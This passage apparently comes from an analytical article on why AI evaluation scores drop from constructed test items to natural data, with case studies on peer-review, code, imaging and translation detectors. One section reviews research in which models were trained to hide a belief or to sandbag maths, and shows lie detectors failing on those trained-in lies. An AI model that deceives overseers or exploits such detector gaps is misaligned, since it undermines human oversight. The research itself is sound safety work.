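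To keep a precision of 97% at a prevalence of 2%, the checker could wrongly flag only one supported sentence in 1,470, instead of one in 30. Thirty supported items are too few to show whether a checker is that good, or even whether its precision in use would be closer to 20% or 40%. If the checker had wrongly flagged two of the thirty instead of one, the estimated precision at 2% prevalence would have been 22% instead of 36%.

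A precision of 36% may still be good enough, depending on how the checker is used. If it highlights sentences for an editor, the editor looks at 154 sentences instead of 3,000 and finds 56 of the 60 errors. Only about one in 700 of the sentences it passes is unsupported. If the checker instead deletes the sentences it flags, it removes 98 good sentences along with 56 bad ones, but the balanced set makes this use look as safe as highlighting.

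A developer who knows the prevalence can make this correction without collecting new items. But the corrected figure assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and in medicine they often don't. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, examined 23 meta-analyses and found that in eight of them at least one of the two measures changed significantly with prevalence. Specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. They think this is probably because factors such as the range of patients affect prevalence, sensitivity and specificity together. The same could happen to the checker if the company improves its summariser, because the crude errors may disappear first, leaving errors that are rarer and harder to catch.

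Usher-Smith and colleagues combine the two effects in a hypothetical example. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. One report compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 people from an orthopaedic clinic, and found a sensitivity and a specificity of 97%. Among those 100 people, about 96% of positive results would be correct. Only about 10% of the doctor's patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, and adjusting for that lowers the figure to 78%. But a second report, which tested the general population, found a sensitivity of only 72% and a specificity of 92%. With those values, half of the doctor's positive results would be wrong, so a doctor who only corrected the first report for prevalence would still be far too confident in them.

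### A detector trained on inserted errors

Both effects appear in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI component that checks scientific peer reviews. The study introduces a benchmark for finding claims in a review that the paper under review contradicts or does not support. In one real case, a reviewer asked why a threshold was set to 0.5, when the paper gave it as 0.2. In another, the reviewer named the wrong version of the language model used in the paper.

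Such errors are rare in real reviews and take expertise to spot, so Lin and colleagues made their own. They collected 38,063 human-written reviews of 12,000 papers from two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and listed 205 kinds of error, such as replacing the year of a citation. For each sentence, a language model picked out the kinds of error that could occur there naturally and rewrote the sentence to contain one. It discarded rewrites that still meant the same as the original. The benchmark pairs each altered review with the unaltered one.

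Lin and colleagues then trained a detector based on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using altered and unaltered reviews from ICLR 2024. They tested it on constructed reviews from NeurIPS 2024, which were not in its training data. For whole reviews, its precision was 0.87, its recall 0.85 and its accuracy 0.86. These figures are consistent with a test set in which half the reviews contain an error. If so, the detector wrongly flagged about 12.7% of the unaltered reviews.

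For the test on natural material, two experts read 1,161 real NeurIPS 2024 reviews against the papers, without seeing any detector's output. They found errors in 20, a prevalence of 1.7%. The detector flagged all 20, a result Lin and colleagues stress, but it also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews. Its precision was therefore about 7% (20 of 272 flags).

The fall from 87% to 7% can be split into steps by changing one quantity at a time:

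| | Errors found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed reviews, half with errors | 85% | 12.7% | 87% |
| Same rates, but 20 errors in 1,161 reviews | 17 | 145 | 10.5% |
| False-alarm rate rises to 22.1% | 17 | 252 | 6.3% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 20 | 252 | 7.4% |

Almost all of the fall in the share of flags that are correct comes from lower prevalence. If the detector had had the same recall and false-alarm rate on real reviews as on constructed ones, about nine flags in ten would still have been wrong. The odds that a flag is correct fell by a factor of about 84. Lower prevalence divided them by 57 and extra false alarms by a further 1.74, while better recall multiplied them by 1.18. Unlike percentage-point contributions, these factors don't depend on the order in which the changes are applied.

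The extra false alarms look unimportant when measured by precision, because it is already low by that stage. Accuracy shows their effect more clearly. The change in prevalence alone would have left accuracy at about 87%, but on the real reviews it was 78%. People would also have to read 272 flagged reviews instead of the 162 that the constructed results predict.

### Why the detector raised more false alarms on real reviews

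One possible reason is the way Lin and colleagues chose their unaltered reviews. Human-written reviews can contain mistakes, and counting those reviews as free of errors would spoil the benchmark. So Lin and colleagues used a language model to compare each review with the meta-review, a senior reviewer's summary of the discussion about a paper, and kept only reviews that clearly agreed with it. This is a sensible way to get cleaner labels, but it favours clear cases, because reviews with unusual or disputed criticisms were more likely to drop out. The 1,161 real reviews had not been through this filter. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it may bias the benchmark towards reviews whose main points influenced the final assessment.

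The results for other models don't fit the explanation that the filter simply left reviews that are easier to clear. If it had, every detector should have raised fewer false alarms on the constructed set. In the table below, the rates for constructed reviews follow from the published precision and recall, again assuming that half the reviews contained errors. "Prompted" means the model received instructions but no training on the benchmark.

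| Detector | False alarms, constructed reviews | False alarms, real reviews | Real errors found | Precision, real reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 13% | 22% | 20 of 20 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 11% | 23% | 16 of 20 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 36% | 30% | 19 of 20 | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 82% | 33% | 20 of 20 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, prompted | not reported | 0.3% | 17 of 20 | 85% |

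Both trained detectors raised many more false alarms on real reviews, while the two prompted models with results on both sets raised fewer, so the increase probably has to do with the detectors' training. They learned to separate altered reviews from a filtered set of originals, and they may wrongly flag a real review that resembles neither. When Lin and colleagues inspected flags by hand, they also found that reviewers sometimes repeat an exaggerated claim from the paper they are reviewing. The detector may then flag the review for the paper's exaggeration.

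Lin and colleagues checked whether the detector had merely learned the writing habits of the model that inserted the errors. They had two other models, from different developers, insert new errors. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, changed by about two points or less on whole reviews. This is good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on one model's style. But all three models worked from the same list of errors and edited reviews from the same filtered pool, so we can't tell from this check how the detector performs on reviews outside that pool.

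Another possible explanation is that the experts missed some errors and some of the 252 apparent false alarms were correct, but a separate exercise suggests that this is not the main reason. The detector also ran on 13,803 real reviews, and experts examined 200 of its flags one by one. They confirmed 11, or 5.5%, close to the 7% from the other sample.

The perfect recall is harder to interpret. Given spectrum bias, we would expect real errors to be harder to find than inserted ones, but here they were not. With only 20 errors, a detector that finds 85% of such errors in the long run would find all 20 about 4% of the time. The detector also flagged more real reviews of every kind, which automatically raises recall. And the experts may have noticed mainly the conspicuous errors, which would make these 20 fairly plain cases.

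Training on constructed reviews made Qwen3-32B better at judging real ones. The trained version found one more error than the prompted version and raised 85 fewer false alarms. But the constructed test set overstated the improvement. Training cut the false-alarm rate by almost two thirds on that set and by a quarter on real reviews.

Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, shows that high precision is possible even when errors are rare. It flagged 20 reviews and was right about 17 of them. Its false-alarm rate was about a quarter of one per cent, roughly what the formula requires at such a low prevalence. That rate is based on only three false alarms, but with six, precision would still have been 74%.

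Which detector is better depends on how serious a missed error would be. The trained Qwen3-32B found three errors that Claude missed, but it also raised 249 more false alarms, or 83 for each extra error found. Lin and colleagues suggest using it as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. That would spare a human reader more than three quarters of the 1,161 reviews. But if Claude made the final decision, it might well miss the same three errors again.

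A team with only the results from the constructed set would probably not have considered a prompted model. The best prompted model on that set classified 63% of reviews correctly, against 86% for the trained Qwen3-32B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 58%, because it flagged nearly three quarters of the unaltered reviews.

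## How scores change on natural model outputs and real user inputs

Lin and colleagues' detector found every error in real peer reviews, but it lost most of its precision there because errors were rare. In similar comparisons for other components, some detectors find far fewer natural errors than constructed ones, some do about equally well on both, and a few do better on natural errors.

Ideally, a comparison of constructed and natural items would change only where the items came from. In practice, the natural items often also come from a different model, have less reliable labels, or contain fewer errors, and any of these differences can produce a gap in scores. In most of the studies below, a program or a language model made the constructed items, so the results apply only partly to a test set that a developer wrote by hand.

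### Inserted bugs and real ones

Programs can insert bugs into correct code, for instance by replacing one variable with another, so researchers have often trained and tested bug detectors on inserted bugs. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, tried to explain why detectors with more than 90% accuracy on such tests had a precision below 10% on real software.

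Jingxuan He and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise functions that use the wrong variable. Half of its training examples contained a bug that a program had inserted at random. On new functions with inserted bugs, the classifier was almost perfect. They then replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones from the history of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Precision fell by 7% and recall by 56%. When they also added a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, precision fell to 3%.

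Precision hardly changed at first because half of the functions still contained bugs. Results for another detector in the same paper show the effect of this balance. It had also learned only from inserted bugs, and its test set had 336 functions with real bugs and 61,539 without. Its published precision and recall imply that it found 119 of the bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, or 5.4% of them, which gives a precision of 3.4%. Even if it had found all 336 bugs, precision would have been only 9%. On a balanced set, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of 87%, and the developer would have seen a problem only in the recall of 35%.

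Using real errors did not lower recall in the peer-review study, but it lowered recall a lot here. The real bugs themselves may explain the drop, but they were also in different functions from the inserted bugs, and their functions may have been harder to analyse.

Training experiments by He and colleagues suggest that the bugs themselves do matter. They trained the detector a second time, on a few hundred buggy functions and over a hundred thousand correct ones. When the bugs were real, the detector's precision on real code was 65% and its recall 14%. With inserted bugs in the same proportion, precision was 36% and recall 6%. For another type of bug, a wrong operator such as "<" in place of "<=", real bugs raised recall from 6% to 44%.

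*RTLReviewBench* (2026) avoids the problem of different surrounding code. It tests language models as reviewers of code that describes digital circuits. For 42 designs, it has a correct version, a version with a bug that a language model made while writing the code, and a version with a small deliberate error, such as a flipped comparison. Twelve models reviewed every version, giving 504 reviews of each kind.

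The models missed 28 of the 504 natural bugs and 9 of the 504 inserted ones. Ten of the twelve models missed more natural bugs than inserted ones. The paper suggests that an inserted error changes one visible symbol, whereas a language model's own bug is part of code that the model generated to look right.

The size of this gap depends on the measure. The share of missed bugs tripled, from 1.8% to 5.6%, but sensitivity fell by less than four percentage points. The reviewers' bigger weakness was rejecting about 22% of the correct designs, which was unrelated to the origin of the bugs. Replacing the inserted bugs in a test set with natural ones would therefore improve the estimate of missed bugs but not the estimate of false alarms.

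*RTLReviewBench* also shows that wrong labels can make models seem to have a blind spot. Most models missed 30 to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, but this was partly an artefact of the simulations used to determine which designs were faulty.

### Why accidental bugs are harder

Language models can also produce bugs by accident, and this helps to explain what makes natural bugs difficult. *BugPilot* (2025) used a coding agent, a language model that edits software by itself, to create bugs. The agent introduced some bugs on instruction and others by mistake when told to add a feature. Three models then tried to fix the bugs, and all three had the most trouble with the accidental ones. In Belikova and Rykov's terms, these accidental bugs are semi-natural, because the researchers set up the conditions but did not choose the errors.

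*SWE-Hub* (2026), a system for producing programming tasks, gives an explanation consistent with these results. An inserted bug tends to be very close to the test that fails because of it. Real failures often come from the interaction of several parts of a program, or from a wrong assumption about how one part uses another. A reviewer or repair tool that looks only near the symptom will therefore do better on inserted bugs than on real ones.

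The invented summary checker has similar trouble with sentences that combine facts from different parts of a document. When a developer writes both a two-line passage and a false sentence about it, the passage is so short that the error is very close to the evidence against it.

However, synthetic bugs are not always easier. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) made bugs by learning from real repairs and applying them in reverse, which gave correct code the kinds of faults that those repairs had fixed. Every model in the comparison solved fewer of these tasks at the first attempt than tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from problems that users reported on GitHub.

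But the two sets differ in more than the origin of the bugs. SWE-bench Verified could be easier because it is public, so models may have seen its solutions in training, and because human annotators screened its tasks for clear descriptions. The result is still a good counterexample to the idea that a constructed item must be easier than a natural one, although it concerns repairing bugs, not detecting them.

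A realistic test set needs enough ordinary code as well as real bugs. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) evaluated security tools, most of them based on language models, on 265 known vulnerabilities and on 24 active software projects. The researchers examined 6,442 of the warnings from the active projects and classified the causes of 5,896 false ones, which means more than 91% of the examined warnings were wrong. Testing only on a list of known vulnerabilities could not have revealed this high share of false warnings. The sample combines warnings from several tools, so the figure doesn't give the precision of any one of them.

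### Invented structures in brain scans

The same issues arise with natural outputs in medical imaging, where image-restoration models sharpen poor scans. These models sometimes add structures that are not in the patient's brain or distort real ones. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) wanted to train a detector for such errors but had too few labelled examples, so they generated more.

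Kim and colleagues' method starts from a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. Normally each step moves the result closer to the patient's scan. In a few randomly placed patches, they reversed this and pushed the image away from the truth. They made intrinsic errors, which contradict the poor scan that the model received, and extrinsic errors, which are consistent with that scan but differ from the patient's real anatomy. A detector that sees only the scan and the restored image therefore has less evidence of extrinsic errors.

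The detector was trained entirely on this machine-generated material. On new images of the same sort, its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones. On 300 hand-labelled natural outputs from three other restoration models, its AUROC was 0.73.

The size of that gap depends on the mix of error types among the natural errors. The two kinds of error were equally common in the constructed test, which makes its combined AUROC 0.84, or 11 points above the natural result. If nearly all of the natural errors were extrinsic, the relevant figure would be 0.77, and the gap would be only 4 points. A gap that small could be chance, since the sampling error with 300 images split evenly between faulty and sound would be about 6 points in either direction.

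Labels could explain much of the larger gap as well. When two experts marked errors in patches of 50 images, their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.30. Labelling whole images may be easier, but some of the 300 labels are probably wrong. Suppose a share α of the images labelled faulty are really sound, a share β of those labelled sound are really faulty, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then the measured AUROC is

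0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − α − β)

If the detector's true AUROC on natural errors were 0.84, wrong labels in 16% of each group would lower the measured figure to 0.73. So the detector may have been just as good on natural outputs as on constructed ones. The natural outputs also came from different restoration models, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the errors' origin.

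Kim and colleagues also compared measures that score a restored image against the true one. Their own measure, SHAFE, can use any of several image-recognition models to extract features from the two images. They tried three:

| Model used in SHAFE | AUROC, intrinsic errors | AUROC, extrinsic errors | AUROC, natural outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
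| DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The three versions rank in the opposite order on intrinsic errors and on natural outputs. A team that picked the version with the best score on intrinsic errors would have chosen the one that did worst on natural outputs, where it was barely better than guessing. Label noise cannot easily explain this reversal, because all three versions were scored against the same 300 labels. Scores can also be higher on natural outputs, as with the DINOv3 version, which did better on them than on either kind of constructed error.

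### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Some components, such as lie detectors for language models, have hardly any natural failures to be tested on. These detectors are meant to tell whether a model believes what it says, and they would be most useful for a capable model that hides a goal from its developers. Nobody has a collection of such models, so researchers create models that lie and test the detectors on those.

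*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, compared two ways of getting models to deceive. In the prompted test, the instructions told a model to lie, or gave it a role or a reason to, before it answered a general-knowledge question. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly under neutral instructions. For the other test, they trained 13 models to hide something. One kind believed that the user was female but denied having any idea of the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English.

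In both tests the lie itself is the model's own text. The difference is in what made the model lie, either an instruction in front of it or earlier training. Three of the detectors had been trained on prompted lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained-in | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
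| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These are medians over the tested models. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 0.50. Apollo and Did-You-Lie are activation classifiers, which take as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Did-You-Lie uses the numbers computed just as the model answers whether it lied. Unrelated Questions follows a suspected lie with 50 yes-or-no questions on other topics and measures how likely the model is to answer yes to each.

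Apollo's balanced accuracy on trained-in lies fell almost to chance. Its AUROC fell much less, and it still scored a lie higher than an honest answer in three pairs out of four. Part of the drop in balanced accuracy therefore comes from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues had set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of a model's replies to ordinary requests. A developer who reported only AUROC would miss how poorly Apollo performs at that setting.

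The fall might also come from the subject of the lies, since concealing a user's gender is quite different from giving a false answer to a quiz question. Cooney and colleagues checked this by instructing the untrained models to hide the user's gender. Apollo and Unrelated Questions did about as badly as before, so the kind of lie was enough to cause their failure. Did-You-Lie had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these prompted lies, so its weakness on the trained models is more likely to come from the training.

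Without that check, all three results would have suggested that trained-in lies are harder to detect. For two of the detectors, the better explanation is that the prompted test set covered too narrow a range of lies, even with 64 different instructions to lie.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But the researchers had used that same reasoning to confirm that the models held the beliefs they denied, and had discarded training examples in which the belief was not visible. This selection of clear items, which Cooney and colleagues acknowledge, favours a detector that reads the reasoning.

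The trained-in lies are also artificial. The researchers collected a model's replies under secret instructions, then trained it to give similar replies without the instructions. They warn that the trained models probably still resemble instructed ones. Detectors might do even worse on a model that learned to lie in some other way, but the study can't show whether they would.

### A model's own outputs are not always enough

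Such failures may occur because earlier detectors were trained on lies that people had written for the model. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on a model's own lies would work better. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In some settings, a model gave a correct answer when asked neutrally and a false one under pressure. In others, it pretended to lack an ability or agreed with a user's mistake.

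They then trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect lies, using half of the lie types and keeping the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, hardly better than asking the untrained model whether the text was a lie. Neither longer training nor more varied training data helped.

Detectors seemed to transfer between lies that looked alike. One that had learned to recognise false claims of being unable to draw pictures with text characters also recognised deliberately bad chess play, but one trained on factual lies did not recognise lies told in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues think the detectors learned the surface form of each setting, and they offer three reasons why there was nothing more general to learn. A model may be unable to tell what caused its own answer. Some apparent lies may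 be reflexes, as when an unsure model gives way to the user's opinion. Playing a role may also temporarily change what the model believes, so that its false statement is not a lie.

The last two reasons concern labels, and about a quarter of the labels in this study changed when a stronger model reviewed them. That instability could lower the scores on new lie types, but it doesn't easily explain the 0.95, since the detectors apparently predicted the labels well for types they had seen.

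All of these items were a model's own text, but the 0.95 still predicted poorly how well the next kind of lie would be detected. A test set of only genuine outputs can still leave out most of the ways a model fails. The developer of the summary checker would have this problem with 60 real sentences if they all came from summaries of the same type of document.

### Requests from users

Components that read requests face a different population, because users decide what to write. The best-known reassuring result comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained activation classifiers to detect high-stakes interactions, meaning conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They used about 8,000 training examples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested the classifiers on six existing collections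 of text, including medical records and messages about mental health. The best classifiers had a mean AUROC above 0.91.

This is good evidence that a component can learn from machine-written examples and still work on human text. The examples varied widely in subject, tone, length and language, and the researchers removed those that a simple word count could classify. The result is weaker evidence about how far a score on constructed items can be trusted. Judging that requires comparing the same component's scores on constructed and natural items, and the 0.91 is only one of those two scores.

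The test collections were also easier than a stream of real requests would be. GPT-4o labelled them, as it had the training examples, and the researchers dropped every item that it rated as ambiguous or labelled with low confidence, then balanced the classes. One of the six collections was synthetic. Another consists of red-teaming attempts, which were written by testers trying to provoke bad behaviour, not by users who wanted an answer.

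The best classifier caught 43% of high-stakes items at a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes ones. If one request in a hundred were high-stakes, about 30% of its flags would be correct, compared with 98% on the balanced sets. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using the classifier as a first filter that takes little compute, with a larger model checking the uncertain cases.

Some of the gap between constructed and real text remained even when measured by AUROC. McKenzie and colleagues report in a summary of the work that adding 32 labelled examples from the collection where the classifier would be used raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 examples raised it above 0.97. A classifier that had fully learned the task from GPT-4o's examples would have gained little from these additions. But some of the improvement may come from learning how GPT-4o labels each collection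 rather than from handling its text better.

McKenzie and colleagues also hand-wrote roughly a hundred difficult prompts. In one, a person asks whether it was wrong to fetch a food delivery through the emergency exit. The classifier labeled this high-stakes, but changed its answer when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It still depended partly on alarming words, even though they had filtered its training data to prevent this. The small hand-written set was useful for finding this weakness because the researchers could change one word at a time, but it could not show how often users write such prompts.

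Real requests can also be difficult because they omit information. *SWE-Hub* reports that in tasks with inserted bugs, the description often reveals where the fault is, because its writer knew. A user who reports a real failure describes what went wrong on the screen. A developer who tests a router or classifier on well-informed requests might therefore be giving it an easier job than customers will.

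*Fact over Fiction* (Obeysekara and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes a similar problem with a detector of invented content in translations from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Informal Sinhala often leaves out the subject of a sentence. English needs one, so a translation program has to add a word such as "he" or "they". The detector may flag this correct addition as an invention because its training labels treated unmatched words as errors. Someone who wrote test sentences in formal Sinhala would probably never see this false alarm.

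### Questions by people and by models

Most of the constructed items so far came from machines. If people write harder items than machines do, the gap would be smaller for a hand-written set than these studies suggest. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compared human and machine authors directly, using two reading tests that paid workers had written from Wikipedia passages. CondaQA is about the implications of negated statements, and DROP requires steps such as counting or subtraction. Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions for both tests under the same guidelines. They kept a question only if one of them judged it valid and at least two of three people agreed on its answer.

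| Model answering | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers. The DROP figures measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

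Every model did better on the model-written questions, by an average of 7 points for CondaQA and 21 for DROP. This does not seem to come from a model's familiarity with its own style, since GPT-4-Turbo gained less on CondaQA than three of the other four models. The pattern did not always hold on a stricter measure, which requires a model to answer the same question correctly for four versions of a passage. Llama-3.3-70B did this for 51% of the human-written sets and 36% of the model-written ones.

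The large gap on DROP has another possible explanation. The people who wrote its original questions could submit one only if an older language model failed to answer it. Writing questions to defeat a model is known to lower scores, and GPT-4-Turbo wrote its questions without this restriction. The comparison on CondaQA is fairer in this respect, and its gap is a third as large. Requiring people to agree on the answer may also have made the model-written questions easier, because it removes ambiguous ones.

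Gill and colleagues stress that the human-written and model-written versions of CondaQA rank the models differently. GPT-4o comes last of the five on the human-written questions and first on the model-written ones. This matters to a developer choosing between two versions of a component. But the evidence for any particular ranking is weak. Most of the percentages are consistent with a model-written set of 59 questions. If that is its size, fewer than three questions separate first place from fourth. On DROP, where the models' scores are further apart, both versions rank them the same way.

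So people can write harder items than a machine, at least when their instructions ask for difficulty. That doesn't show that hand-written questions are as hard as natural ones, because none of these questions came from someone who wanted to know the answer.

### When to expect a large gap

Judging constructed items by whether they look real is unreliable. Gill and colleagues asked 16 language researchers to compare human-written and machine-written items without knowing which was which. The researchers more often preferred the machine-written items, which followed the guidelines more closely, but models scored higher on them. The two experts who tried to pick out HalluGen's artificial errors were right 50.5% of the time, no better than chance.

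*SWE-Synth* (2025) did the same for bugs. Eleven programmers judged whether a bug was real or synthetic, and 55% of their 377 answers were correct. This shows that the synthetic bugs looked plausible in a short piece of code, but they could still be easier or harder for a detector than real ones, because a detector may rely on regularities that people don't notice or miss things that people see at once.

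A better sign is whether a component can do well on the test without doing its task. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke checked this for their translation detector, which had an AUROC of 0.970 on translations they had damaged by machine, for example by swapping names or changing numbers. They then trained another version that was given only the English. Judging a translation should be impossible without the original, but this version still reached 0.850, so the damaged English must have contained clues of its own.

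The main detector did not depend on those clues alone. Its AUROC fell to about chance when the researchers removed the original, and it flagged every correct translation that they paired with the wrong original. But a score of 0.970 is less impressive on a test where 0.850 is possible without doing the task. The developer of the summary checker could run the same check by hiding the source passages. If another model can still identify which of the 60 sentences are unsupported, their wording contains clues.

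Training on constructed items also seems to increase the gap, particularly when the test items come from the same process. The bug detectors, the lie detectors and the peer-review detector all learned from constructed or deliberately provoked examples, and all did worse in some respect on other material. The hardware reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* had not been trained on items from the same process as the test, and their sensitivity fell by less than four points. In Hopkins and colleagues' study, large models that were simply asked about lying often did better than smaller models trained to detect it.

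McKenzie and colleagues' classifier is an exception, perhaps because its training examples were so varied. Variety alone does not reliably solve the problem, since adding more kinds of lies did not help Hopkins and colleagues' detectors. Danger may have a more uniform meaning across conversations than lying has across situations, which would let a classifier learn it from varied examples, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains their results.

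The size of the gap also depends on which metric the developer uses. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold or prevalence, so it usually changes least. Balanced accuracy drops when the threshold is badly placed, as with Apollo, and precision depends on both the threshold and prevalence. Studies that report gaps in different metrics may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

### What published comparisons may hide

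Many studies never compare test scores with scores on natural outputs. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke ran their detector on the output of eight translation systems, but they had no labels to show which flags were right. The detector flagged between 51 and 433 of each system's 1,485 translations. In the constructed test, it had wrongly flagged 4.5% of correct translations. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 67 of 1,485 correct translations, so all 51 flags for the least-flagged system could be false alarms. They acknowledge that thresholds set on balanced synthetic data flag too much real output.

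Jing, Billa and Godbout (2024), in *On A Scale From 1 to 5*, tested checkers much like the invented one on summaries and descriptions from the production systems of Expedia, a travel company. They had plenty of material, but it contained too few natural errors, so they had GPT-4o write some. In one case it changed the price of a booking, and in another it kept the price but added that the amount was about the cost of a new iPhone 14.

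This design tests false alarms on natural outputs and detection on constructed errors. GPT-4, the best checker, gave the lowest possible rating to 6.8% of 1,393 correct sentences, mainly because a single sentence left out information from the full text. That figure is useful to a developer, but the test can't show how many of the company's natural errors GPT-4 would catch. The constructed errors include comparing the price of a booking to that of a phone, which a summariser seldom does.

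Studies that do make the comparison can leave out the errors that matter most. He and colleagues collected real bugs by searching for code changes that matched the types of bug their program could insert. This was necessary for a fair test, but it limits the comparison to differences within a type. In the formula for optimistic bias, the comparison measures the within-type term and leaves out much of the case-mix term. A detector of wrong variables will miss every real bug of a type it was not designed for, and the comparison will not count those misses.

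Natural test sets also consist of errors that somebody noticed. Security researchers had already found all 265 vulnerabilities, and experts had to recognise the lies, bugs or false structures in the other studies before anyone could score a detector on them. Errors that both people and detectors overlook are absent from both sides of the comparison. This makes natural errors look easier to detect than they are, which tends to hide a gap in scores.

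Researchers' aims may influence which results get published. Researchers who introduce a collection of real errors have a reason to stress a large gap, as He and colleagues and *RTLReviewBench* do, while those who introduce a method for generating errors, as HalluGen and *SWE-at-Scale* do, have a reason to stress a small one. These motives don't make the results wrong, but the average published gap would be a poor estimate of the typical gap.

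None of these studies tests a few dozen items that developers wrote for their own component. The closest human-written items come from the workers who wrote the reading questions and the researchers who tried to fool the high-stakes classifier. Both groups were aiming for difficult items, so their results can't show how much a score rises when the author writes plain examples of what the component should catch.

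## When the author of the test knows the system

The developer of the summary checker wrote both its instructions and its 60 test items. The developer effect is what this adds to the optimistic bias. It equals the checker's expected score on the developer's items minus its expected score on items written by a hypothetical outsider, who has the same skill and time but knows only what the checker is for, not how it works. The effect is only part of the bias, because the outsider's items may also be easier than customers' sentences.

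The developer may have written items that fit the checker's rules too well or that give away the answers. The developer may also have kept changing the checker until it passed the items.

### Items that match the component's rules

Suppose the checker prompts a language model to look for wrong dates, names, places and quantities. It catches 96% of unsupported sentences with these kinds of errors and 60% of the others (both numbers are invented). A developer who has this list of errors in mind will tend to write test examples that contain them.

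| Source of 30 unsupported sentences | Errors on the list | Other errors | Expected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 27 | 3 | 92.4% |
| Outsider | 18 | 12 | 81.6% |
| Customers' summaries | 15 | 15 | 78.0% |

Sensitivity is 14.4 points higher on the developer's items than on customers' sentences. The developer's knowledge accounts for 10.8 of those points, and the other 3.6 also appear with the outsider's items. The developer's set is good evidence that the checker follows its instructions, but not that the instructions cover the right errors.

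Test authors can choose items that favour the result they expect without meaning to. Psychologists who study reading compare how people respond to different groups of words, and they often pick the words themselves. Forster (2000) demonstrated that experimenters have implicit knowledge of how word properties affect performance in these tasks. A researcher who expects faster responses to one group could therefore choose words that favour this result without noticing. The demonstration does not show how often this has distorted published studies.

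A developer who wanted to break the checker could use the list to write 30 errors that are not on it, and the expected sensitivity would be only 60%. An outsider would have to guess which errors the list leaves out.

A developer may also reuse the component's vocabulary in the test. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) measured how much this matters for AI agents with a long-term memory, which may retrieve a plan that the user has since cancelled. The paper tested whether language models and simpler programs can detect, before retrieving anything, that the memory holds an outdated record relevant to a question. The models received only a summary of the memory, with counts of records and names such as "hiking preference".

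One of the simpler programs, a name lookup, compared the meaning of each question with the names listed as outdated. Mullick and Tüzün rewrote 115 questions so that they shared no content word with any name. The lookup's AUROC fell by only 0.02. AUROC fell further for two smaller language models, GPT-4.1 mini and Haiku 4.5, and a program that matched only words necessarily fell to chance. The rewritten questions were also vaguer than the originals, so the loss of shared words may not fully explain the two models' decline.

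Developers also know what form of input their component expects, and the test items they write by hand usually have that form. In a product, the input often comes from another program that makes mistakes. Mullick and Tüzün first gave the models tidy summaries based on the correct records, then summaries based on what FR-Bank, a memory system they had built, had recorded. FR-Bank had marked 5,968 entries as out of date, when the correct number was about 102.

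| Component | AUROC, correct summaries | AUROC, FR-Bank's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Name lookup | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The summary checker could have the same problem. Another program has to split each summary into sentences first, and it may produce fragments that the developer would never write.

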